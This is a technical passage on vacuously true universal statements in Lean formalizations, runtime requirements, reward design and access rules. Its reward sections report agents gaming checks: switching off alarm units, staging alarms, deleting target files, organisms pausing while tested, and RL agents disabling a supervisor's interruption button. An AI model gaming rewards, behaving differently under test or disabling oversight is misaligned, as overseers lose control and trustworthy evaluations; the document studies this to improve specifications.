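*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) detects some of these theorems by replacing a proved theorem's conclusion with VacQ, a placeholder that Lean has no facts about, and testing whether the same proof still compiles. The proof should normally fail, because it was written for a different conclusion. If it still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the hypotheses. Engineers make a similar replacement in model checking when they put "false" in place of q.

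The case that prompted this check came from their project to formalize the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a reference work of the US standards institute NIST. Entry 7.13.5 lists zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function of complex numbers. It covers the zeros whose real and imaginary parts are both positive, in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version contained all these zeros but required their real parts to increase from one to the next.

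No list can include every zero and also order them by increasing real part. Zeros far along the list lie closer and closer to the real axis. A mirror symmetry of the function pairs each of these with a zero close to the imaginary axis, so there are zeros with arbitrarily small real parts. A list ordered by increasing real part would have to start with the smallest, which doesn't exist. The theorem therefore applied to no list, and its proof still compiled without an error.

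The check needs a completed proof, so it can't be used on a statement that nobody has proved yet. Its result also depends on how the proof works. If the hypotheses contradict each other but the proof reaches the conclusion without using the contradiction, replacing the conclusion breaks the proof and the theorem passes the check.

Mei and Douglas combine the vacuity check with two others. One has language models compare the Lean statement with the original text, and the other tests equations numerically at sample points. A method's accepted-error rate is the share of the statements it accepts that are labelled incorrect in the data set. The table gives this rate for the combined checks and for a single judgement by GPT-5.5. The last column gives the share of statements labelled correct that the combined checks flagged.

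| Data set | Combined checks | GPT-5.5 alone | Statements labelled correct that the combined checks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLMF statements | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% |
| Beyond Compilation (graduate mathematics) | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% |

Some flags in the last column were correct, because the statements had been mislabelled. On Beyond Compilation, expert reviewers found 61 real defects and 35 false alarms among the flagged statements labelled correct.

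The accepted-error rates do not measure how well vacuity detection works by itself. The check that replaces the conclusion did not run on Beyond Compilation or ProofNet, because their statements come without proofs. For those statements, the vacuity check only tested whether a trivial proof method could prove them.

The vacuity check raised 39 flags across those two data sets and RLM25, a collection of 617 statements from research projects. Twenty-one of the flags were false alarms. A trivial proof does not always mean that a statement is faulty, because some correct statements follow directly from a definition. Mei and Douglas plan to distinguish such cases from contradictory hypotheses.

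Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, look for vacuous theorems without waiting for the theorems to be proved. Their program tries to prove that a theorem's hypotheses can't all be true, using Lean's standard methods for simplification and linear arithmetic. It can catch a theorem about a whole number that is both less than 0 and greater than 0, but probably not the theorem about the Fresnel integral, whose contradiction depends on where the zeros lie. Lean also allows types with no members, and a second program looks for "for all" statements over them.

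Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran these and other checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 (399 in one passage) came with a machine-checked certificate that a statement was unprovable, vacuous or otherwise unsound. The certified findings include 199 improper axioms, all in one collection, and 79 counterexamples. They give no separate figure for vacuous theorems. They also count different versions of the same collection separately, so the totals are not error rates.

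One of their examples shows how overlooking a single case can leave a class empty. An olympiad problem concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. An early formalization expressed "minimal" by requiring that no number smaller than N be a period. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean, 0 is a period of every word. No word could therefore satisfy the hypotheses, and a model proved the theorem in a few lines by deriving a contradiction from them. Restricting the requirement to numbers greater than 0 fixes the formalization.

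### Why translating back into English misses the problem

Monty, the tool for Java assertions, checks a formula by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original sentence. This comparison can expose many errors, but it will probably miss a lost existence assumption, because the plain conditional translates back into the engineer's original sentence.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which one language model describes the formula in English without seeing the requirement, because a model that has just read the requirement tends to read it into the formula. Another model then reads only the description and the requirement, and judges whether they express the same guarantee.

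The tool's test set contains 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement, written for four proof and verification systems. In some pairs the statement matches the requirement, and in others it does not. About a third of the pairs contain a formula that may look damaged but keeps its original meaning, such as one with a double negation, so that a judge can't score well just by noticing edits.

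The score is the average of two rates: how often the judge accepts a faithful formula and how often it rejects an unfaithful one. A single model given both the requirement and the formula scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the formal language. When it was also given a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors, it scored between 83.0 and 88.9. Claimcheck scored between 87.9 and 93.1. Its score dropped by 0.8 to 3.0 points when its first model was given the requirement, mainly because Claimcheck then missed more unfaithful formulas.

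The advantage may not last as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge in the study, already scored above 91 in a single call. A version of claimcheck that gave the judge the formula as well scored within a point of what Gemini achieved with the list alone.

If an engineer used claimcheck on the morning form, which the manager reads as reporting that there were alarms, the judge would probably accept the plain conditional. Withholding the requirement from the first model makes no difference, because "every" is the natural English for this formula.

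The formula with a non-emptiness clause could do worse, even though it is the one the manager wanted. Its description would be something like "There was at least one alarm, and every alarm was acknowledged within 60 seconds." A judge looking for discrepancies may reject it because the form doesn't require at least one alarm.

The study does not test either outcome, so both are predictions based on how the tool works. For the three proof assistants in the benchmark, Amster and colleagues made unfaithful formulas by negating statements, changing numbers or inequalities, and replacing "for all" with "there is". None of these changes adds or removes a non-emptiness clause.

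The last change itself involves an existence assumption. The "there is" version is not weaker than the original in an empty domain, where "for all" is true and "there is" is false. Amster and colleagues describe it as strictly weaker except in domains with exactly one member, so they evidently assumed, as most readers would, that the domain has members.

VERIMED's round trip goes one step further than claimcheck. A model translates the formulas into English and then back into formulas, and the solver tests whether the two sets of formulas are equivalent. All 64 dialysis requirements passed. When Hall and Eiers repeated the test with 144 requirements for a pump that delivers painkillers, 135 passed on the first try and the other nine passed after one round of repairs.

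For the alarm requirement, a round trip would turn the plain conditional into a sentence with "every" and then back into the plain conditional. The two formulas are equivalent, so the requirement passes. If the original translation dropped the existence assumption, the second one drops it too, and the solver finds no difference. A perfect score therefore shows that the translations are stable, but not that they preserve what the author assumed. Hall and Eiers call such signals useful but incomplete.

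VERIMED's test for ambiguity has a similar weakness. The model formalizes each requirement five times, and the solver looks for differences between the versions. The test flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. Two of them gave thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the versions differed at exactly 200. But if a model always translates "every" with the plain conditional, all five versions will match even if the sentence is ambiguous about an empty class.

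Comparing texts can also miss vacuity when the texts visibly differ, as with the DLMF entry on Fresnel integrals. The source orders the zeros by absolute value and the Lean version orders them by real part, so an accurate English description of the Lean version would have revealed the change. Language models still classified the Lean version as faithful, both with and without a translation back into English, as did every other method Mei and Douglas tried. A more careful comparison might have caught that mistake, but it would not help with the alarm requirement, because the two English sentences are identical.

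A better description would also say what the formula's value is when the class is empty: "Every alarm raised overnight was acknowledged within 60 seconds; this also counts as true if there were no alarms." The judge could then see that the form doesn't settle that case and refer the question to the manager.

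## Reward conditions that an empty class satisfies

When a model checker reports a vacuous pass, the cause is usually an oversight, such as an unconnected sensor. This changes when a requirement serves as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring a higher score, called the reward. Evolutionary search generates variants of a program and keeps the ones that score best.

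Suppose an agent's score depends on whether every alarm gets a response within 60 seconds. The agent can raise its score by responding faster or by having fewer alarms to respond to, and with no alarms it cannot fail. If it can switch off the alarm unit, it can earn the reward by causing a night like night D.

### What scoring rules return for an empty class

Let each alarm score 1 if the staff acknowledge it in time and 0 if they do not. There are several ways to combine these scores into one result for the night:

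| Rule | Night A | Night B | Nights C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All alarms acknowledged" | true | false | true |
| Product of the scores | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of missed alarms | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum of the scores | 1 | 0 | +∞ |
| Mean of the scores | 1 | 2/3 | undefined |
| Number of acknowledged alarms | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The values in the last column are chosen so that the results for two parts of a night combine into the result for the whole night. If we split a night at 2 a.m., we get the whole night's count of missed alarms by adding the counts for the two parts, and its product by multiplying their products. If no alarm goes off before 2 a.m., the early part must leave the result unchanged, so its count has to be 0 and its product 1. For the same reason, "all" has to be true, and the minimum has to be at least as large as any possible score, hence +∞. The mean has no such value, because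 it divides the total by the number of alarms, and 0/0 is undefined.

Python returns 1 for the product of an empty list and 0 for its sum, but raises an error for its minimum or mean. A programmer who wants to prevent a crash has to supply a default value, and may pick 1 or 0 without considering what behavior that choice would reward.

Under the first three rules, a night with no alarms scores the same as a perfect one. Under the minimum, it scores higher than any night with alarms. If the score is the number of acknowledged alarms, a night with no alarms gets the lowest possible score, and the agent can earn more by raising more alarms, including false ones.

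Many testing tools use a graded version of temporal logic, in which a formula has a number instead of a truth value. The number is positive if the formula is true, and larger the further the formula is from being false. At each moment, the value of "if p, then q" is either how far p is from being true or how far q is from being false, whichever is larger. The value of "whenever p, then q" is the smallest of these values across all moments.

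Suppose an alarm goes off when an oven passes 400 °C, and the requirement is that someone responds to every alarm. At 250 °C the oven is 150 degrees short of the trigger, so the requirement scores at least 150 at that moment, even if nobody would respond to an alarm. An agent rewarded with this score can raise it by keeping the temperature, or just the sensor reading, well below 400 °C.

### Choosing the reward for an empty night

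Suppose the reward for a night with alarms is 1 if the staff acknowledge all of them in time and 0 otherwise, and the reward for a night without alarms is c. The plain conditional corresponds to c = 1, and the formula with a non-emptiness clause corresponds to c = 0. The three-valued quantifier gives no value for a night without alarms, so the designer still has to choose c.

Half of all nights are quiet, and the others have two alarms each. The staff acknowledge each alarm in time with probability 0.9, independently of the other, so a night with two alarms succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that runs the control room has three options:

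- It works normally. Half the nights pay c and half pay 0.81 on average, which makes 0.405 + 0.5c.
- It switches the alarm unit off. Every night pays c.
- It stages an alarm on quiet nights. If no alarm has gone off by shortly before 6 a.m., it sets one off itself. A quiet night then pays 0.9 on average instead of c, and the overall average is 0.405 + 0.45 = 0.855.

Switching off pays more than normal work when c > 0.405 + 0.5c, which means c > 0.81. Staging pays more than normal work when c < 0.9. Every number is above 0.81 or below 0.9, so no constant c removes both incentives. Between 0.81 and 0.9, both tricks pay:

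| c | Normal work | Unit off | Staged alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.855 |
| 0.5 | 0.655 | 0.5 | 0.855 |
| 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 1 | 0.855 |

With c = 1, even staff who never missed an alarm could only match the reward for switching off the unit. An agent that can combine the tricks might keep the unit off all night, switch it on just before 6 a.m. and stage a single alarm. This earns 0.9 every night, which is more than any of the three options earns when c is below 0.9.

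The two thresholds differ because success is less likely on a night with real alarms than on a night with a staged one. The agent gains by switching off when c exceeds the chance of success on a night with alarms, and by staging an alarm when c is below the chance of success with a staged alarm. If the busy nights had only one alarm, both thresholds would be 0.9, and with c = 0.9 the agent would gain nothing from either trick. If the agent could ensure a timely response to every staged alarm, it would gain by staging one for any c below 1.

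The calculation assumes that neither action carries a penalty. If switching off carries a penalty of s per night and staging carries a penalty of k, the thresholds become 0.81 + 2s and 0.9 − k. A suitable c exists if k + 2s is at least 0.09. For example, with c = 0.9, a penalty of 0.045 for switching off is enough even if staging has no penalty.

The calculation also assumes that the reward depends only on the log, and that the log doesn't show who caused an alarm or whether the unit was on. An agent that has the ovens repaired so they no longer overheat will also produce more nights without alarms. The manager would welcome this, but the agent would get the same reward for disconnecting the unit.

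Counting alarms instead of judging whole nights removes either the incentive to switch off or the incentive to stage alarms, but not both. With a penalty of 1 for each missed alarm, the average nightly penalty is 0.1 for normal work, 0.15 with staging, and zero after switching off. With a reward of 1 for each acknowledged alarm, the average nightly reward is 0.9 for normal work, zero after switching off, and 1.35 with one staged alarm on every quiet night.

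### Empty lists and deleted files

Amster and colleagues, who built claimcheck, give the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order.

Their example is hypothetical, but evolutionary search had already produced such a program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments with unexpected results. One concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by generating variants and breeding more from those that pass more tests. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.

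The tests amount to the universal statement that every item with a successor is no larger than its successor. Empty lists and one-item lists contain no item with a successor, so a program that always returned [] or [7] would pass vacuously. A program that always returned [1, 2, 3] would also pass, but not vacuously, because 1 and 2 have successors and neither is larger than its successor.

Requiring at least two items in the output would exclude the empty list but not [1, 2, 3]. It would also reject the correct answer when the input is empty. The underlying fault is that the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, and returning the empty list is the simplest way to exploit that.

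In another experiment, programs scored higher the closer their output was to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One program had deleted the target files, and the test function then gave every program a perfect score. The function may have added up differences, which would return 0, a perfect score, when there was nothing to compare. Lehman and colleagues say only that the scores resulted from the way the test function was written. If it did add up differences, the program itself had emptied the class, as someone did on night D by switching off the unit.

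A third case does not involve an empty class. Experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computations, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. The limit applied to computation rather than elapsed time, so a sleeping program never reached it.

### Credit for doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined tests for agents that carry out whole tasks. One of these, τ-bench, has agents serve customers by looking up information and changing records. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. An agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35%.

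τ-bench scores a task by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the replies contain every required piece of information. If a request is impossible, the correct database is the unchanged one. If the task also requires no particular information, the condition on the replies is vacuously true.

Only the condition on the replies involves an empty class. The database check has records to compare, and leaving them unchanged is the right outcome. But the check is weak because it can't distinguish an agent that read the fare rules and refused from one that never looked at them. Zhu and colleagues classify the problem as a failure of task validity, meaning an agent can pass without the ability the task should measure.

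The empty-response agent did not come from training. But if the τ-bench score were used as a reward, an agent could get 38% of the maximum on the airline tasks by doing nothing. Early in training, that might well be more than it could get by trying to help.

A class can also be empty because of how the test inputs were chosen. The function ReLU, common in neural networks, returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Zhu and colleagues note that testing such a function on random negative inputs is uninformative. A program that always returns 0 passes all these tests, and the requirement "the program returns every positive input unchanged" holds vacuously because the tests contain no positive inputs.

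### Learned policies that avoid the trigger

Sometimes a search avoids the trigger only during a check. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to prevent mutations from making small, self-copying programs copy faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

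The copying speed stayed constant at first but later rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognize it and stop copying while it ran. They therefore didn't trigger deletion, which required faster copying in the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking each program's speed along its line of descent and deleting those that would have outpaced their ancestors.

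Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, examines whether agents trained by reinforcement learning avoid the triggers in their requirements. His main experiment uses FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. If the agent enters a square labelled "act", it must later visit one labelled "reset":

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

One eight-move path to the goal visits "act" and then "reset", and another of the same length avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward for reaching the goal. To tell them apart, Bacchiani replaces "reset" with "false", as in vacuity detection for model checking, but tests the result on runs of a trained agent. The last part of the formula becomes G ¬act. The path that avoids "act" satisfies this too, so the requirement to reset made no difference to it.

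Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. The first was given for reaching the goal, regardless of the formula. The second was given only at the end of a run, if the run satisfied the formula. The third added intermediate rewards for progress towards satisfying it. He measured how often the reset requirement made no difference in an agent's successful runs, and compared this vacuity score with the average for equally successful agents.

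| Reward | Mean difference in vacuity score | 95% interval | Agents that avoided "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | about 28 of 49 |
| Formula, paid at the end | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Formula, with intermediate payments | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | about 24 of 50 |

The last column is calculated from his results and assumes that each trained agent always takes the same path, since this grid involves no chance. It leaves out one agent that did not satisfy the formula. More than half the agents avoided "act" even when the reward ignored the formula, so the formula can't be the only reason they avoided it. Rewarding agents at the end for satisfying the formula raised the share that avoided "act" from about 57% to 88%.

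Avoiding "act" brings no higher reward than visiting both squares. The two rewards based on the formula have the same best policies (rules for choosing actions) because each intermediate reward is the change in Φ, a measure of progress. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the final value of Φ minus its initial value, and the final value depends only on whether the run satisfied the formula.

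The difference must therefore come from how the agents learn. Perhaps an untrained agent that enters "act" often misses "reset" and earns nothing, so it learns early to avoid "act". The incentive to avoid the trigger would be stronger in the control room, because even trained staff miss some alarms.

In a taxi simulation, the agent had to visit a maintenance location after a maintenance warning. Every trained agent avoided getting the warning, whatever its reward, so their perfect compliance record does not show whether they would have gone for maintenance. Bacchiani attributes this to the environment rather than to the reward.

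Another of his test cases more closely resembles night D. A supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal, but the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. With only the task reward, 47 of 50 agents learned to press the button, but none did when rewards were based on a formula that forbids pressing it. If the designer had rewarded "whenever the supervisor interrupts, the agent stops", an agent that disabled the interruption would have satisfied the requirement vacuously.

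An engineer might test whether a requirement influenced training by removing it and training a new agent. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can mislead. A policy that is certain to satisfy the full formula is also certain to satisfy the weaker one left after the removal, so it earns the maximum reward under both. Suppose a reward requires locked doors and a timely response to every alarm. An agent that locks the doors and switches off the alarm unit earns the maximum with or without the alarm requirement. Any difference between the two trained agents may reflect only which of several equally good policies each happened to learn.

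To show that the effect of a formula can still be measured, Bacchiani gave one group of agents a goal that required visiting "act" and another group a goal that forbade it. All 50 agents in each group learned to meet their goal. But his environments are small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, and FrozenLake is the only one in which the reward affected vacuity among equally successful agents. The results do not show how common this effect is in larger systems.

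### Searching for violations

Engineers also use optimization for falsification, the search for inputs that make a system violate a requirement. An empty class doesn't help this search, because a run in which the requirement's trigger never occurs cannot contain a violation.

In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) counted the runs of a simulated automatic transmission that satisfied a requirement vacuously, because its trigger never occurred. One requirement was that after a shift into first gear, the transmission must not shift to another gear within 2.5 seconds. The trigger never occurred in 1,994 of 2,000 runs, so only six runs tested the requirement. A similar requirement about shifting from second gear to first and back was satisfied vacuously in 1,989 of 2,000 runs.

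Another of their requirements is that within 10 seconds the car goes faster than 80, and that from then on the engine speed stays below 4,500. They give the formula as

F[0,10](v ≥ 80 → G[0,30](ω ≤ 4500))

where v is the speed of the car, ω is the engine speed and the brackets contain time limits in seconds. The formula has "if ... then" where the English has "and". This matters because G(p → q) is vacuously true only if p never happens, while F(p → q) needs just one moment without p. The formula is therefore true if the car is slower than 80 at any moment in the first 10 seconds, as a car starting from rest always is. An agent rewarded for satisfying it could leave the car parked.

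The same mistake appeared in a survey, in an answer by someone with a background in formal logic. The task was to formalize the requirement that a car exceed a speed of 100 at some moment in the first 30 seconds and then stay above it for 20 seconds. The answer was

F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100))

This formula is always true. If the speed is 100 or less at some moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment. Otherwise the speed is above 100 for the entire 30 seconds, so it stays above 100 for the first 20. A reward based on this formula would therefore give the same reward whatever the car did.

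A search can avoid wasting runs by first looking for inputs that set off the trigger and only then for a violation. Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, tested this method, called vacuity-aware falsification, on an engine model from Toyota. From 1 to 5 seconds after a sharp throttle change, the air-fuel ratio error had to stay within a narrow limit. Each method had 50 attempts to find a violation, of up to 100 runs each.

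The number of successful attempts rose from 9 to 29 with simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck, but only from 7 to 9 with random sampling. When the researchers designed every input to contain a sharp throttle change, however, simulated annealing succeeded in only 4 of 50 attempts. Those inputs had a single pulse each, which may have left fewer chances for a violation. Dokhanchi and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was finding a bad response rather than setting off the trigger, so avoiding vacuous runs probably does not explain the whole improvement from 9 to 29.

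## When to add a non-emptiness clause

An engineer who knows how to write a formula that is false when a requirement had nothing to apply to, and how to detect that case, still has to decide whether the formula should be false. He has five options for the alarm requirement. He can leave the formula plain, conjoin a non-emptiness clause, or state as an assumption about the environment that there will be alarms. He can also have the program return "not applicable" as a third verdict besides pass and fail, or ask the manager who wrote the requirement what she wants.

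### Five responses on the four nights

The options agree on nights A and B, which had three alarms each, and differ on the nights without any:

| Response | Night A | Night B | Night C | Night D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the formula plain | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Conjoin the clause | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Assume that there are alarms | pass | fail | assumption false | assumption false |
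| Return "not applicable" | pass | fail | not applicable | not applicable |
| Ask the manager | pass | fail | her decision | her decision |

The plain formula passes night D, when someone had switched off the alarm unit. Adding the non-emptiness clause makes night D fail, but it also makes night C fail, when the staff had no alarms to acknowledge and could have passed only by setting one off themselves. If half of all nights are quiet, the check will report about 180 failures a year in which nobody did anything wrong, and a night like D will look the same as the rest.

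Treating the existence of alarms as an assumption takes the blame off the staff. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the role of such assumptions with the control system of a lift. A requirement R is something the customer wants the machine to bring about, for instance that the lift comes when someone presses a button. An environment assertion E holds whatever the machine does. One example is that the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds once the motor is on and set to "up". A specification S describes what the machine does at the points where it meets its environment, such as the motor switch. R should follow from E and S:

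E, S ⊢ R

The engineer could add "at least one alarm goes off every night" to E. But Jackson reserves E for what people know to be true, and everybody in the factory knows that some nights are quiet. The assumption may also have no effect. If the staff owe a response only on condition that it holds, the requirement becomes

∃a Alarm(a) → ∀a(Alarm(a) → Ack(a))

Putting "if there are alarms" in front of the plain conditional produces an equivalent formula. When there are alarms, the "if" part is true and only the plain conditional remains. When there are none, both formulas are true. The assumption therefore makes a difference only if someone tests it separately every morning and knows what to do when it is false.

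Marking a night without alarms "not applicable" avoids both the undeserved pass and the undeserved failure, but whoever adds up the results must still decide how to count that night. Suppose 15 nights in a 30-night month had no alarms, and on the other 15 the staff acknowledged every alarm except on one night, when they missed one. The pass rate is 93% if the nights without alarms are excluded, 97% if they count as passes and 47% if they count as failures.

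The first four responses all treat nights C and D alike, because neither night has any alarms. When the manager took it for granted that there would be alarms, she may really have been relying on something else, namely that an alarm would have gone off if anything had gone wrong. That needs a condition of its own. For example, the unit could send a signal every minute, and the engineer could require

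∀m(Minute(m) → Signal(m))

where Minute(m) means that m is a minute of the night. This is another plain universal formula, but the clock determines its subject class and nobody can empty it. If the unit was on throughout nights A, B and C, this condition and the plain alarm formula together give pass, fail, pass and fail, which is probably what the manager had in mind.

The signal shows only that the unit is on. A sensor could still be disconnected, so the manager might schedule a test alarm every evening to check. The engineer should count test alarms separately, because they would otherwise satisfy the non-emptiness clause every night, even though the staff's response to an expected alarm is poor evidence of how they respond to an unexpected one.

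If the engineer asks the manager, he should ask about cases, not logic. "What should the form show if no alarm goes off?" and "What if the unit was off?" are easier to answer than "Does your sentence have existential import?" He needs to ask both questions about cases, because someone who has only thought of quiet nights may say that the form should show a pass, then change her mind when she hears about night D.

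### What the engineer needs to know

In a specification with hundreds of requirements, the engineer can't ask the author about every "all", but can often work out the answer from who controls the members of the class, what it would mean if there were none, and how people will use the statement.

A non-emptiness clause makes sense as a demand only if it is addressed to somebody who can supply the members. Jackson divides events by who controls them. In his lift system, the computer controls when the motor goes on, and passengers control when they press a button. He argues that a specification must reduce to rules such as "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t", where the machine controls e. One of his sample requirements is that the doors of a stationary lift begin to open within 0.5 seconds after a passenger presses the open-doors button. If an engineer adds to this requirement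 that some passenger presses the button, no program can ensure that the lift meets it.

A non-emptiness clause is not enough when the people or programs that must meet a requirement can control which members its subject class has. For example, an agent required to answer every alarm may be able to switch off the alarm unit. It can then satisfy the plain formula by preventing any alarms, and if a non-emptiness clause is added, it can still comply by producing one alarm that is easy to answer. It is safer to have somebody else choose the members or to specify which members the class must have.

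An empty class can be normal, desirable or a sign that something has failed. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, has turned this distinction into a setting. Its monitoring service, CloudWatch, raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a threshold, and sometimes there are no measurements. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes four choices:

- "notBreaching" treats missing measurements as good, like the plain formula.
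- "breaching" treats them as bad, like the formula with a non-emptiness clause.
- "missing", the usual default, puts the alarm into a state called INSUFFICIENT_DATA if there are no recent measurements at all. This is a "not applicable" verdict.
- "ignore" keeps the alarm in its previous state. None of the five responses does this. On the morning form it would repeat the result of the last night that had an alarm.

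According to AWS, the best way to treat missing data depends on the measurement and the alarm's purpose. Some services produce a data point only when an error occurs, so having none is a good sign. Other measurements arrive continually, so a gap suggests that something is wrong. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* similarly recommends treating missing data as "breaching" for heartbeat signals, "where silence means trouble". The overnight alarms are like the error counts, and the minute-by-minute signal from the alarm unit is like a heartbeat, which is another reason to give them separate conditions.

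Whether to add the clause also depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict. Measurements from a healthy server can briefly fail to arrive, so for alarms that automatically stop or reboot a server, AWS recommends using the "missing" setting and acting only on a definite alarm.

A CloudWatch alarm can watch several series, such as one for each server. If one series drops out of the results altogether, CloudWatch marks it OK whatever the setting, which could hide a server that has stopped reporting. The setting applies to the alarm as a whole only if no series is left.

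The use of a statement is harder to recognize, because the formula can be the same for different uses. Jackson calls a description optative if it expresses a wish and indicative if it states what is claimed to be a fact. A lecture slide, the University of Washington's *Optative vs. indicative moods*, illustrates the difference with shoes on an escalator:

∀x(OnEscalator(x) → ∃y(PairOfShoes(y) ∧ IsWearing(x, y)))

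If a barefoot person steps onto an escalator, the claim that everyone on it wears shoes is false, whereas a rule requiring shoes remains in force and the person has broken it. An empty escalator doesn't make the claim false or violate the rule. If a designer assumes that all riders wear shoes, perhaps to decide how wide a gap is safe, the assumption causes no problem when there are no riders.

A universal statement normally depends on its class having members only when it is a report of evidence, rather than a demand or an assumption. An inspector might report that "everyone on the escalator was wearing shoes" to show that passengers obey the rule, but this is no evidence of obedience if nobody was on the escalator. Such reports are indicative in Jackson's terms, but they differ from assumptions because readers will draw conclusions from what the inspector observed. So the engineer should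 ask which of the three a statement is when deciding whether to add a non-emptiness clause.

### Intruders, backups and approvers

The plain formula, without a non-emptiness clause, fits the rule "All intruders are reported" because the rule is a demand on the guards, intruders decide for themselves whether to come, and the owner hopes that none do. If the clause were added, the guards would violate the rule every night that no intruder came.

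A plain assertion can also express the rule. In an example from Wong and Hung, Peter repeats the landowner Joe's warning about trespassers to make John aware of it. What Peter says is true because Joe has such a rule, whether or not anyone trespasses. Similarly, a guard who tells a new colleague "all intruders are reported" is describing the rule and does not imply that there have been any intruders. The past-tense report "all intruders last night were reported" would imply that there were some.

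However, the plain formula needs a separate condition that the cameras were working, as with the alarm unit. A program that evaluates the formula can only check the intruders that the cameras detected. If someone has unplugged the cameras, that class is empty and the program reports a pass, even if intruders are in the building.

"All backups were restored successfully in the test" is a report of evidence. The people who run the test choose which backups go into it, and a test without backups has failed to do its job. If the test program looks in the wrong folder and finds no backups, the plain formula is true. This sentence needs the clause:

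∃b Tested(b) ∧ ∀b(Tested(b) → Restored(b))

But the clause still lets a company with 400 backups test one of them and sign the report. If readers will take "all backups" to mean all 400, the subject class should come from the company's inventory:

∃b Backup(b) ∧ ∀b(Backup(b) → (Tested(b) ∧ Restored(b)))

Now a backup that the program never found makes the formula false. The non-emptiness clause is still useful, because an empty inventory would mean that the company has no backups or that the program could not read the list.

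It is less clear whether "All approvers have signed" needs a non-emptiness clause. Suppose a payment goes out as soon as this sentence is true. The list of approvers may be empty because the payment is too small to need approval, or because someone forgot to fill it in. The organization controls the list, but the person who wants the payment may be able to edit it, and deleting a name is easier than getting a signature.

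This is a case for asking the author. Until she answers, the program should hold the payment, because it is usually easier to release a late payment than to recover one that should not have gone out. If small payments really are exempt, the engineer should write that into the rule:

Small ∨ (∃x Approver(x) ∧ ∀x(Approver(x) → Signed(x)))

An empty list then releases nothing by itself.

### Permission to delete a tag

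AWS customers face the approver problem when they write access rules. A rule in its access management service, IAM, either allows or denies an action and can depend on conditions. In AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys*, one rule lets users delete only two labels, or tags, from a server: "environment" and "cost-center". The condition uses an operator called ForAllValues, which tests whether every tag in the request is on the permitted list:

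∀k(InRequest(k) → Permitted(k))

A request to delete "environment", or both tags, matches, but a request to delete "environment" and "dept" does not. A request that names no tags also satisfies ForAllValues, because it contains no tag outside the list. AWS warns that an allow rule can be too permissive as a result, and advises that such rules always include a second condition, Null, set to "false". This condition works as a non-emptiness clause: it requires the key to be present and to have a value, so the request without tags no longer matches. In another version of the page, AWS says only that authors "can include" the check.

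The effect of an empty class depends on whether the rule allows or denies. A second operator, ForAnyValue, tests whether at least one value matches, so it is false when there are none. AWS's *Multivalued context key examples* also has a rule that uses ForAllValues to deny a request. Taken by itself, each combination has the following effect on a request without any values:

| Type of rule | Operator | Condition | Effect |
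|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | ForAllValues | true | allows the request |
| Allow | ForAnyValue | false | does not allow it |
| Deny | ForAllValues | true | denies the request |
| Deny | ForAnyValue | false | does not deny it |

A request may get through unexpectedly in the first and last rows, but only the first involves a vacuously true universal. In the last row, an existential condition is false because there are no members, so a prohibition doesn't apply. AWS recommends an explicit check for the missing key in that case too. An engineer who considers adding a clause only to formulas with "all" may therefore overlook the same problem in a prohibition that uses "some".

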